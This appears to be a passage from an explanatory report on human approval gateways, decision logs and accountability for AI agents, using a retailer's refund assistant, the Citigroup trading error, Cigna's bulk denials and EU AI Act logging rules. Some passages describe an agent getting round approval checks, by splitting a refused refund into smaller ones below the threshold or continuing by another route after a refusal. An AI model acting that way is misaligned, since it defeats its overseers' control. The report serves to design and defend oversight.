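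A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once and did, without scrolling down. The hard blocks still cancelled $248 billion of the order. A final box showed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Other controls stopped much of that, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order 14 minutes later. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

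The last box showed a correct figure more than 3,000 times the intended one, on a screen with little else to read, and the trader still approved it. The PRA notes that in an earlier incident on the same desk, in 2020, a trader said the warning pop-up appeared often. Citigroup's auditors also found that year that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks.

Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of an order, most recently $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added such a limit there 11 days after the trade. It also cut the hard limit on each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million.

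This is a reason for the retailer not to let the approver override the $5,000 limit. If the manager could dismiss it on the approval screen, it would become one more warning. But a hard limit only stops amounts above it. A $4 billion limit would have let through a $2.9 billion order that was 50 times too large. The retailer's limit would not stop a $1,800 refund that should have been $180, so someone still has to read the amount.

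### How many hours of review a rule creates

The replay by Waghmare and Sufi produced 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs, or about 1.57 per run. Suppose an organisation has 5,000 runs a day and each request takes 30 seconds:

1,904 ÷ 1,209 × 5,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 236,000 seconds ≈ 66 hours a day

If one person can review requests for six hours a day, the organisation needs 11 reviewers, and each decides more than 700 requests a day. Anthropic's testers were missing about 95 per cent of dangerous commands after 50 requests.

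The 30 seconds are an assumption. Yan's participants took about 8 seconds per prompt when every action needed their approval, which would reduce the total to about 17 hours, but they let through four in ten unrequested actions. Volunteers using the best screen in the other experiment took 33.2 seconds, which would raise the total to 73 hours. They also refused 14 per cent of legitimate requests. Reviewers who did the same would block about 1,100 legitimate actions a day.

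Changing the escalation rule changes both the workload and what reaches a person. These figures use the same 5,000 runs and 30 seconds:

| When the gateway asks | Requests per run | Hours of review a day | Attack actions held, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every tool call | 7.25 | 302 | 29 |
| Before irreversible or costly actions, including possible data leaks | 1.57 | 66 | 29 |
| Before every action that writes something | 1.57 | 65 | 18 |
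| Before severe actions only | 0.90 | 37 | 9 |

Asking only about severe actions saves 29 hours compared with the second rule, but it would let 20 of the 29 attack actions run without review. The second and third rules take almost the same time, but the second holds 11 more attack actions for review. A designer can therefore gain more by better selecting which actions to escalate than by changing how many are escalated.

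The retailer's workload is easier to limit because the daily cap already restricts refunds to $25,000. It can pay at most 24 refunds above $1,000 a day. At five minutes each, a manager would spend two hours on them, plus time on any requests the manager rejects. If the retailer lowered the threshold to $100, the maximum would rise to 249 refunds and nearly 21 hours. The manager would then have to hurry or find help, and the $1,800 refund would get less attention.

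### One approver, two approvers, a plan or a budget

| Arrangement | Where the retailer might use it | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | The $1,800 refund | A mistake that person overlooks |
| Two approvers | Raising the $5,000 limit | A mistake that both overlook |
| Approval of a whole plan | Refunds for 30 orders lost in a van fire | A wrong amount hidden by a summary |
| Pre-approved budget | Small refunds, up to $2,000 a day in total | Wrong payments small enough to fit |

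A second approver could catch many of the unsafe requests that the first approves, but would also reject some safe ones and double the work. With the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, one person approved 24.2 per cent of unsafe requests and 85.8 per cent of safe ones. If two people with those rates decided independently and both had to agree, they would approve about 6 per cent of unsafe requests and about 74 per cent of safe ones.

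In practice, the two decisions won't be independent, because both people read the same screen and each may count on the other to check it properly. The gateway should hide the first person's answer until the second has decided, and it has to enforce the second approval itself. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders using another Citigroup system changed a limit about 985 times without the required committee approval. According to the PRA, they didn't know they needed it. Two approvers make most sense for rare decisions that affect many later ones, such as changing a limit.

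Approving a plan lets one person decide about many actions together, but it works only if the plan is specific. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one step. If the manager approves "compensate customers affected by the van fire", they won't see that the assistant has entered $1,800 for a $180 order. The plan should list all 30 orders and amounts, and the gateway should allow only those refunds. The gateway still has to check each order's history before paying.

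With a pre-approved budget, the manager decides in advance how much the assistant may spend and doesn't see each payment. Waghmare and Sufi suggest this for compensable actions, such as the courier booking. Paid refunds are harder to recover, but a budget limits the loss. The $180 refund could come out of a daily pool of $2,000. Once the assistant has spent the $2,000, further refunds go to a person until the next day.

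In Yan's experiment, people who could choose "ask" usually did, and then had to make the decisions one at a time. This suggests that the retailer should require the manager to enter an amount and an end date for the budget, and to review a sample of the payments before renewing it.

### Unanswered and rejected requests

An escalation that depends on somebody reading an email can easily go unanswered. On the morning of Citigroup's trade, the team that normally monitored such orders was on leave and another desk was covering. A separate monitoring team emailed that desk about the trade, got no reply and followed up four hours later. The delay did no further harm because the trader had cancelled the order before the first email.

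The retailer's gateway should therefore send each request to a named manager and, if they don't respond within two hours, to a named deputy. If neither has answered when the four-hour hold ends, the refund stays unpaid. The Singapore Consensus says an agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision, so silence can't count as approval. Otherwise, an attacker could get refunds approved by submitting requests at night. The assistant can tell the customer that the review is taking longer than expected. The gateway fetches the records again before anyone decides the next morning.

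The deadline shouldn't push the manager into a quick answer. If requests arrive faster than staff can read them, the retailer should add approvers or let the queue grow, even though some customers will wait. Where waiting could cause injury, as with the gas leak, engineers need to approve the emergency action in advance.

A rejection also needs to cover more than the request itself. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from an agent. The agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. If the manager rejects the $1,800 refund, the gateway should block any other payment or gift card for that order until the manager reopens the case. Otherwise, the assistant could propose a $900 refund, which wouldn't need human approval because it is below the $1,000 threshold.

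## Recording decisions, refusals and outcomes

A gateway can block a second payment for an order only if it has stored the manager's rejection of the first. The retailer's staff also need records to answer questions months later, such as why a customer's refund was refused or who approved a payment. They can find the answers in a decision record, which links a proposal to its evidence, the rules, the decision, any approver and the outcome.

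### A record of the $1,800 refund

Suppose the manager approves the $1,800 refund on 20 October, two weeks after the carrier last scanned the parcel. The record might contain:

| Field | Entry | What staff could not find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Refund $1,800 on order A-20417 to the original card, reason "not received", from the refund assistant on behalf of support worker S-31 | Whether the payment matched the proposal |
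| Evidence references | Stored copies of the complaint, order, refund history and carrier record, each with a fetch time | What the gateway knew, if the carrier later corrects its record |
| Policy version | Refund rules, version 12 | Which limits applied that day |
| Model version | The assistant's model and the version of its instructions; no model judge | Whether an update changed the assistant's behaviour |
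| Decision and reason | Escalated because the amount exceeds $1,000; allowed after approval and a second check | Why the money went out |
| Approver and what was shown | Manager M-07, with a copy of the approval screen | Whether the manager knew that nobody could locate the parcel |
| State before and after | Refunded on this order: $0, then $1,800. Refunded that day: $4,300, then $6,100 | Whether the payment changed what it should have |
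| Outcome | Payment company reported success; next check on 27 October | Whether the money arrived |
| Undo reference | Queue entry Q-5521 until payment; after that, payment P-7730, and the customer must agree to repay | What to cancel, and by what route |

The evidence field should point to stored copies, because the carrier's live page may show "delivered" by the time anyone opens it.

The gateway can't complete the record at once, since the payment follows the proposal by four hours. It should add a new entry for each event, under a shared number, and never edit the earlier ones:

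```
10:00:12  proposed    $1,800, order A-20417
10:00:13  escalated   refunds above $1,000 need a manager
11:20:41  approved    manager M-07
14:00:02  allowed     records fetched again, version 12 passed
14:00:03  sent        to the payment company
14:00:05  paid        payment P-7730
```

If the software crashes just after sending the refund, the log contains "sent" but not "paid", so staff know to ask the payment company before anyone tries again.

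*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also calls for the record to include the agent's reasoning. This could help a developer find out why the assistant proposed a bad refund. It doesn't explain why the gateway allowed it, because the gateway based its decision on the records and the rules. The log should therefore label the reasoning as the assistant's own account.

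### Refusals, timeouts, overrides and rule changes

A log of only completed refunds would omit the refused $6,200 proposal. Without that record, staff could not explain the refusal to the customer or notice that the assistant had proposed two $3,100 refunds a minute later.

In the banking contest that Uchibeke ran, the check denied 2,419 of 4,437 decisions, so a log of only the permitted actions would have left out more than half of them. Ordinary use should produce a much smaller share of denials, because the participants were attacking the system and 1,911 of the denials came from the level that banned every payment. The reason codes are more useful than the total. The check issued 1,453 denials because the passport didn't list the action, 412 because it didn't permit the recipient and 173 because the request was malformed. A sudden rise in unlisted actions could mean that the retailer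 is under attack or that somebody left refunds off the assistant's passport.

A timeout looks like a refusal to the customer, who gets no money either way. But a rejection may need no follow-up, whereas if the manager and the deputy both failed to answer, the retailer needs more approvers. The log should therefore record which approvers the gateway contacted, when it contacted them and when the deadline passed.

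The record of an override needs the name of the person who made it, their authority, their reason and an end date. Uchibeke's specification lets operators configure the gateway to allow actions when the authorisation service is down, and the log records that setting. Without that entry, staff might later assume that the gateway had checked the actions allowed during the outage.

Changes to the rules belong in the same log. Suppose an employee raises the refund limit to $10,000 at 9:00, the assistant pays $6,200 at 9:10, and the employee restores the old limit at 9:30. The refund complied with the rules in force, so its record shows no violation. A reviewer can see the problem only if the log also contains both versions of the rules, who changed them and who approved the change.

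### What a list of tool calls leaves out

Many agent frameworks keep a list of tool calls, in which the refund might appear as "issue_refund, A-20417, 1800, success". The same line would appear whether the manager had approved the refund, the limit check had failed to run, or an operator had switched the gateway off.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, argues that many serious failures of AI systems that work alongside people come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, and that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors doesn't capture these problems.

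Cheng and colleagues give a more detailed sample log from an email agent. It records which model wrote the email, which setting required approval once the email was written, and when the agent began waiting for a person, so a reader can tell why the agent stopped. A language model judged whether the condition for approval was met, and the log includes its reason, which someone can also check. The sample doesn't show which version of the setting applied or what the approver saw. It is an illustration, and the researchers haven't evaluated it in use.

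A longer checklist comes from Sure (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Governance Layer as a Control Plane*, which presents a reference model called AGL-1. It sets out the minimum evidence for seven areas:

| Area | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Retrieving information | The query, who made it, whether they were entitled to the result, the sources with their versions, and a reason code |
| Enforcing policy | The policy and its version, the facts tested, the result, the time, and any exception or approval |
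| Tracing origins | Sources, model and prompt details, earlier decisions, uses of memory, tool calls, approvals, and a hash or location for the final output |
| Memory kept between sessions | Its owner, origin and type, who may write or read it, how long it lasts, past corrections, and how to roll it back |
| Quality of knowledge | How authoritative and recent each source is, gaps in the index, conflicts, replaced documents, and warnings of stale material |
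| Agents' actions | The agent, its plan, its tool calls with inputs and outputs, approvals, results, errors, and any rollback |
| Oversight of all systems | Inventory coverage, how well controls work, violations, answer quality, drift, incidents, adoption, and business results |

Most of the refund record comes from the rows on policy, origins and actions. The last row contains measures for managers, which can't be drawn from a single decision. None of the lists explicitly requires a record of what the approver saw or of the order's state before the payment, and the retailer needs both. Sure presents AGL-1 as a reference model and has not tested it, so the lists are more useful for finding gaps in a design than for proving that a log is sufficient.

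Sure's example of a support agent shows why these details matter. Even if the model does exactly as instructed, the agent might follow an outdated policy, use a tool with wider permissions than those of the employee it works for, and skip an approval. A list of successful tool calls would show none of these failures.

### A hash chain with three entries

Anyone who can edit the log can hide a mistake in it. A hash chain makes many edits detectable by computing each entry's hash from the new record and the hash before it:

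Hₙ = hash(record n, Hₙ₋₁)

Real systems hash the whole record with a function such as SHA-256. A toy version that covers only the amount is easier to follow. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the amount in dollars, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first record uses 1 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| $180, allowed | 31 × 1 + 180 = 211 | 211 |
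| $1,800, escalated | 31 × 211 + 1,800 = 8,341 | 365 |
| $6,200, denied | 31 × 365 + 6,200 = 17,515 | 566 |

If someone changes the first amount to $780, the first hash should be 811, but the log still contains 211. If they correct that too, the second hash no longer matches, because it should now be 22 instead of 365. To hide the edit, they have to replace all three hashes with 811, 22 and 900. Deleting the second entry also breaks the chain, because the third hash should then be 777.

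The formula is public, so whoever controls the whole log can rebuild the chain from any point and make it consistent again.

| What happened | Does the chain alone reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited an old entry | Yes, unless they rebuilt the later hashes | |
| Someone removed or inserted an entry in the middle | Yes, unless they rebuilt the later hashes | |
| Someone removed the newest entries | No | A copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere |
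| The gateway never wrote an entry | No | The payment company's statement |
| The gateway wrote a false entry | No | The original order or carrier record |
| The owner rebuilt the chain | No | An earlier hash kept elsewhere |

Uchibeke's software keeps a separate SHA-256 chain for each agent in write-once storage. Removing one agent's entire log would leave the other chains intact, so the retailer would also need an independent list of its agents to detect the removal.

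The software writes the log entry after it returns the decision. A crash in between could leave a paid refund with no entry. Waiting for the write would add about 9 milliseconds to the 53 the check already takes, which seems a small price for refunds. (The section on testing covers a correct refusal that left no record.)

### Signatures, outside anchoring and separate storage

A digital signature stops an intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key. They can calculate 811, 22 and 900, but they can't sign the new entries. Anyone with the key can, so the people who administer the log shouldn't have access to it. The manager's approval should carry a second signature, made with a key tied to the manager's own login, so that someone who takes over the gateway can't invent approvals. (The next section covers what such a record proves about responsibility.)

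Outside anchoring protects the log against tampering by its owner. Every hour, the retailer could send the latest hash to its auditor or a timestamping service. If the auditor received 566 after the third entry, the retailer can't later present a chain with 900 in that position. The auditor doesn't need to see any customer's data. However, the retailer can still rewrite entries it hasn't yet anchored, and anchoring works only if someone compares the hashes. Signatures and anchors also don't show whether an entry was accurate when it was recorded.

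Hash chains can reveal that log entries were deleted but can't restore them. A log stored beside the system it describes could also be lost with it, as Grigorev's backups were. The retailer therefore needs a copy of the log in a separate account, where the gateway can add entries but not change or delete them.

The payment company's statement is another useful record because the retailer can't edit it. Software can compare it with the gateway's log every day. A payment with no log entry suggests that something bypassed the gateway or that the log is incomplete. An entry marked "paid" with no matching payment may be false, or the refund may have failed.

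### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor it in use.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those systems must be able to log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require a hash chain or a signature for any system.

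Two other articles cover how long to keep the logs. As adopted in 2024, Article 19 applies to providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, and Article 26 applies to deployers, which use it. Both groups must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19* page and the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. Financial firms covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents those rules already require.

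Each duty covers only logs under the company's control. If a company rents a high-risk agent, the supplier may hold some of the logs, so the contract should give the company access to them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The new dates are:

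| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Screening job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness, remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, or their safety components, where those laws require an outside assessment | Some medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before the date that applies to it is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The wording of Article 12 is unchanged in the later copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

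The retailer's refund assistant probably falls into neither group, so these articles wouldn't require the retailer to keep a log. The retailer would need to check again if it used the assistant to decide which customers could buy on credit.

For covered companies, the main uncertainty is how much of people's involvement they must log. The engineering guidance in aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* links Article 12 to logs of the model's outputs, versions of its data and records of its training. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* treats ordinary system logs as insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share. The legal text only partly supports that view, because it mentions human verifiers for just one kind of system when it could have included them for all.

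But Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to exercise it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove this. It calls for a named reviewer, a definition of what that person may decide and what triggers their involvement, and a record of what happened. A deployer that logs approvals would have this evidence whichever reading of Article 12 is correct.

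A technical standard may eventually settle the log format. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A company should check the standard's current status, and whether the EU has recognised it, before building a log around it.

### Personal data, secrets and volume

A full record of the $1,800 refund contains the customer's name, purchases and complaint, which may mention an illness or a divorce. The retailer has to protect this data and delete it once there is no good reason to keep it. datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six-month retention period as a baseline for companies the Act covers. The retailer can't rely on that baseline for its refund assistant, so it has to justify its own retention periods. It might keep the complaint until the time for disputes has passed, and the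 amount and date for as long as its accounting rules require.

If the retailer deletes a complaint from an entry in the hash chain, the entry's hash changes and the chain no longer verifies. The retailer can avoid this by storing the complaint outside the chain, along with a long random number. The chained entry then contains only a hash of the two combined. When the complaint is due for deletion, the retailer deletes both it and the random number, and the chain still verifies. The random number prevents anyone from recovering a short complaint by guessing its text and comparing hashes. The retailer would need legal advice on whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data.

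Logs can also leak passwords and access keys. If the gateway copies every parameter of every tool call, everyone who can open the log can read any key those parameters contain. Searching the log for keys afterwards will miss those in unusual formats. It is safer to log only approved fields for each tool and to replace any credential with an identifier.

The volume of logs depends mostly on how much text each entry contains. In the earlier example, 5,000 runs a day with 7.25 tool calls each produce 36,250 calls a day. At 4 kilobytes per entry, six months of logs take up about 27 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. If each entry also contains 200 kilobytes of conversation and documents, the total is about 1.3 terabytes, with far more personal data to protect. The gateway can keep short entries for order lookups and full ones for refunds, refusals and overrides.

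Nobody can read 36,250 entries a day, and even overrides can go unexamined, as they did at Citigroup. The retailer should give a named employee a short weekly report of overrides, timeouts, rule changes, unmatched payments and unusual rises in refusals. That person also needs time to investigate and the authority to pause the assistant.

### Reconstructing a decision from the log

The best test of a log is to have someone reconstruct a decision from it. For the $1,800 refund, an employee who had no part in it could start from the payment company's statement, which would also expose a missing entry. Using only the log and the stored copies, the employee would:

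1. Find the proposal and check that its order, amount and card match the payment.
2. Load version 12 of the rules, enter the stored evidence and run the policy engine. It should escalate the refund.
3. Open the saved approval screen, compare it with the evidence, and confirm that the manager could approve that amount.
4. Add the approval and the records fetched at 14:00, then run the engine again. It should allow the refund.
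5. Check that the state afterwards matches the payment, and that somebody followed up the outcome on 27 October.

If the employee has to ask a developer what happened, the log has failed the test, even if the developer knows the answer. The retailer should repeat the test with a refusal, a timeout and an override. These may not have led to a payment, so the test should start from a customer's complaint or the approver's inbox.

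A decision by a model judge is harder to reconstruct, because the model may give a different verdict on the same material or its supplier may have withdrawn it. Even if a second run gives the same verdict, that does not prove the first was right. The employee can still check whether the log contains the model's version, everything it received, its verdict and the reasons it gave.

A small sample can miss rare faults. If 1 per cent of records are incomplete, a random sample of 30 chosen for reconstruction has only a 26 per cent chance of including at least one incomplete record (1 − 0.99³⁰). With 300 records, the chance is 95 per cent. Software should therefore check every record for empty fields and broken references, leaving people free to examine whether the contents make sense.

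The retailer should also test whether it can detect tampering. Using separate copies of the log, an employee can edit one entry, delete the last ten entries, and change an entry and then recompute the hashes from that point on. The hash check should detect the simple edit. Comparing the log with the auditor's hashes should detect the other two changes if the retailer had already sent the auditor hashes covering the affected entries.

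## Showing who is responsible for an action

Suppose an employee reconstructs the $1,800 refund from the log and finds that it was a mistake. The carrier delivered the parcel on 12 October, but the retailer's link to the carrier's system had stopped updating, so the gateway fetched an old record. On 20 October the manager approved the refund, believing that nobody could locate the parcel. The retailer knows what happened but must still work out who is responsible, and "responsible" can mean at least four things.

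### Cause, authority, liability and answerability

The payment had several causes. The customer made a false or mistaken claim, the assistant proposed a refund, the link failed and the payment system sent the money. Knowing these causes helps staff repair the process, but it doesn't show who should be held responsible for the result.

The manager authorised the payment, because the retailer had given that manager permission to commit the money.

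Legal liability determines who has to bear the loss or pay damages. The retailer has lost $1,800 and may be able to recover it from the customer, or from a contractor that maintained the link. Whether it can do so depends on contracts and the country's law, not on anything in the gateway.

Answerability means that an identifiable person had authority over an action and can be asked to justify it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a relationship between someone who acts and a forum that can question them. For the retailer, the forum might be an auditor, the board or a court. The manager who approved this refund and whoever was in charge of the carrier link would both have to explain it.

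Hill separates these ideas because, in practice, one often applies to a person when another doesn't. For example, a person may have authority but little information, or may have to account for a process they can't change. The article is theoretical and doesn't test its claims, but the distinctions are useful when assigning roles.

### Five roles behind a refund

| Role | What this person decides | What they answer for | Power they need |
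|---|---|---|---|
| Policy author | What the rules allow and when they require approval | A limit or condition that lets wrong refunds through | To change the rules |
| Evidence owner | Which records the gateway fetches and how recent they must be | Stale, missing or false records | To suspend refunds that depend on a failed source |
| Approver | Whether to pay one escalated refund | Their judgement of the records on the screen | To refuse |
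| Gateway operator | How the gateway runs, including during updates and outages | Refunds that went round the gateway, and missing log entries | To stop payments |
| Executive | Which refunds the retailer pays without anyone looking | The losses that automatic approval brings | To withdraw automatic approval, and to pay for more reviewers |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar division in a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist can override a wrong result for one patient. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across patients, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups, and a clinical lead can suspend it. Each person's powers match what they can see. A radiologist who looks at one scan at a time may never notice that the tool does badly on a whole group of patients, just as a manager who looks at one refund at a time may miss a failed carrier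 link.

In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles. Even then, it is worth having someone other than the policy author accept automatic approval, because authors tend to overlook gaps in their own rules.

The table has no row for the assistant or for the company that supplies the model. The assistant can generate an explanation of the refund, but as Hill points out, that is different from holding an accountable position, accepting someone's evaluation or providing a remedy. The supplier may have obligations to the retailer under their contract, but it has no authority over the retailer's money, so someone at the retailer has to answer for choosing the model.

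### When nobody saw the refund

The gateway pays the $180 refund without human approval. If the log contains only "approved by system", a customer or auditor has nobody to question.

Requiring a person to look at every refund isn't realistic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them, and would let organisations relax approval for agents that have proved reliable. According to Hill, people exercise authority over automated decisions earlier, when an executive approves the objectives, thresholds and permissions. The people who wrote and accepted the rule are therefore responsible for the $180 refund.

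People have to take on responsibility before anything goes wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that whether people are responsible for a harm, and to what extent, depends on the obligations they already had. If the retailer never gave anyone the job of checking the carrier link, it will struggle to hold a particular employee to account when the link fails. The executive then has to explain why nobody was given the job.

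For an automatic refund, the decision record might include:

```
decision           allowed automatically, refund rules version 12
rule written by    P-04, payments policy
accepted by        E-02, head of customer operations, 1 September 2026
covers             lost parcels up to $1,000, at most $2,000 a day
condition          carrier scans are arriving normally
expected error     2% of the money goes to wrong refunds
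checked by         S-09, who reviews 50 paid refunds a month
expires            31 December 2026
evidence owner     D-11
gateway operator   G-03
```

The "expected error" line shows the executive the loss they are accepting. If the assistant spends the full $2,000 every day and 2 per cent of it goes to wrong refunds, the retailer loses $40 a day, or $14,600 a year. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) recommends that a policy state which errors it tolerates, at what rate, under what use and against what kind of adversary, and who reviews the cases it gets wrong. The recommendation is for policies that no software can enforce exactly. Software can enforce a dollar limit exactly, but whether a parcel is really lost is uncertain enough for the advice to apply.

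The "condition" line guards against what Hill calls qualification attrition, in which important conditions drop out as people summarise an analysis for others. Suppose an analyst writes that wrong refunds stay below 2 per cent as long as the carrier's scans are working. A manager shortens this to "error rate below 2 per cent" for a briefing, and the executive accepts automatic refunds on that basis. When the scanners fail for a weekend, the executive is responsible for a risk they never saw, even though nobody in the chain made an obvious mistake. Keeping the condition in the record lets the executive see it, and the gateway can enforce it by suspending automatic refunds when scans stop arriving.

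If the executive leaves the company, their successor should have to accept the rule by the expiry date, or automatic approval should end. The gateway can also require an executive's acceptance before it loads any rule that allows payments without approval.

### The forward and backward links

Researchers on "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons, have tried to define when people are still responsible for what a machine does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential version with two conditions. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people concerned, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands it both technically and morally.

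Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn this into properties that engineers can design for. One of them consists of two links:

- **Forward link:** a person who makes a decision with moral consequences is aware of their responsibility at that moment, even if an AI system later carries the decision out.
- **Backward link:** for any consequence of the system's actions, someone can readily identify the human decisions that led to it.

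A gateway is well suited to providing the backward link from an action to the people responsible for it. An auditor can trace payment P-7730 to the manager who approved the $1,800 refund, the version of the rules that sent it to that manager, and the person who wrote those rules. The link breaks if a refund bypasses the gateway. It can also break when too many people are involved, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". A record with twelve names and no explanation is hardly better than "approved by system", so the gateway should store each person's name with their decision.

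The forward link is harder to prove, because it depends on what somebody understood at the time. The gateway can show the manager the message "You are authorising this payment and may have to explain why." A click proves that the manager had the chance to read the message, but not that they understood it.

| Refund | Backward link | Forward link |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800, approved by the manager | Yes, through the log | Only if the manager understood what they were approving |
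| $180, paid automatically | Yes, if the record includes who accepted the rule | Only if the executive knew what the rule would pay without review |
| $60 goodwill, approved by a model judge | Yes, if the record includes who chose to rely on the judge | Weak if nobody told that person how often the judge is wrong |
| $180, under a rule accepted by someone who has left | To a person who can no longer change anything | Broken until a successor accepts the rule |

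Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe their properties as necessary but not sufficient, and don't specify how much of each is enough. They also acknowledge that people can fully control a system and deliberately misuse it.

### When a signature puts the blame on the wrong person

The main objection to using signatures to show responsibility is that they may assign it to someone who never had a real choice. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

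A gateway makes it easier to blame the wrong person. If a retailer sends a manager 200 refunds an hour to approve, the manager has only 18 seconds for each, but the log will still show the manager's signature and the exact time on every one. Such a detailed, tamper-proof record would be strong evidence against a manager who had little chance to check the refunds.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies help legitimise flawed algorithms by creating a false sense of security. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works before they use it. Experiments in which people often approved dangerous actions support his concern.

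*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a similar argument from the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who warns that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures they can't realistically prevent. She also sees a risk that stronger human oversight comes with weaker safeguards elsewhere. This would happen if the retailer removed the $5,000 limit because a manager now reads every large refund.

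These objections are convincing against signatures alone, but weaker against what Hill calls authorisation with answerability, which connects a commitment to identifiable authority, reasons that others can inspect, a real ability to intervene, and a forum entitled to an explanation. Amer and colleagues similarly argue that a human approval step isn't responsible oversight by itself, and that accountable people need information, time and authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Their example is a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on the AI system's recommendations.

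For the retailer's manager, the conditions for real authorisation would be:

- **Information.** The screen shows the records, any conflict between them and what nobody knows.
- **Time.** The manager has the five minutes per refund that the retailer planned for, not a few seconds.
- **Competence.** The manager knows the refund policy, and which carriers' scans are unreliable.
- **Power to refuse.** A refusal stops the payment, and the manager doesn't suffer for it.

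The last, the power to refuse, is the easiest to fake. Every approval screen has a "Reject" button, but it gives managers little power if the retailer ranks them by how quickly they clear the queue, or if a director routinely reverses their refusals.

When a condition is missing, responsibility should move to the person who could have provided it. If the manager had only a few seconds per refund, the executive who decided on staffing has to explain that. With the stale carrier record, the manager saw a plausible scan date and had no way to know that the link was broken, so the evidence owner bears more of the responsibility. But the moral crumple zone doesn't excuse a manager who had all four conditions and approved the refund without reading it.

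If the retailer can't meet the conditions at a reasonable cost, Hill suggests that making the commitment smaller or easier to reverse may be more defensible than producing more documents. For refunds, this could mean a lower limit or a longer hold.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. A system called PxDx compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. Company doctors then signed off on denying the mismatches in batches. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors didn't open the patients' files.

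At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending just 30 seconds on each would have taken 2,500.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology that matched codes, didn't use AI and helped pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. The review took place after treatment, so according to the company it didn't deny anyone care, but a patient could still be left with the bill.

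Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to who decided the claims. If a doctor signs a batch of denials without opening the files, the people who drew up the list of acceptable diagnoses have in effect decided each claim. The doctor's name lets an auditor trace a denial to the person who formally authorised it, but not to the people whose judgement determined it. An accurate record would have described these denials as automatic and named whoever accepted the list.

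Members of Cigna's plans are suing the insurer in a federal court in California, alleging that it unlawfully used an automated tool to deny their claims. On 30 October, they asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

### A score that decides: the *SCHUFA* judgment

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related question on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms but withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that the lender made the decision.

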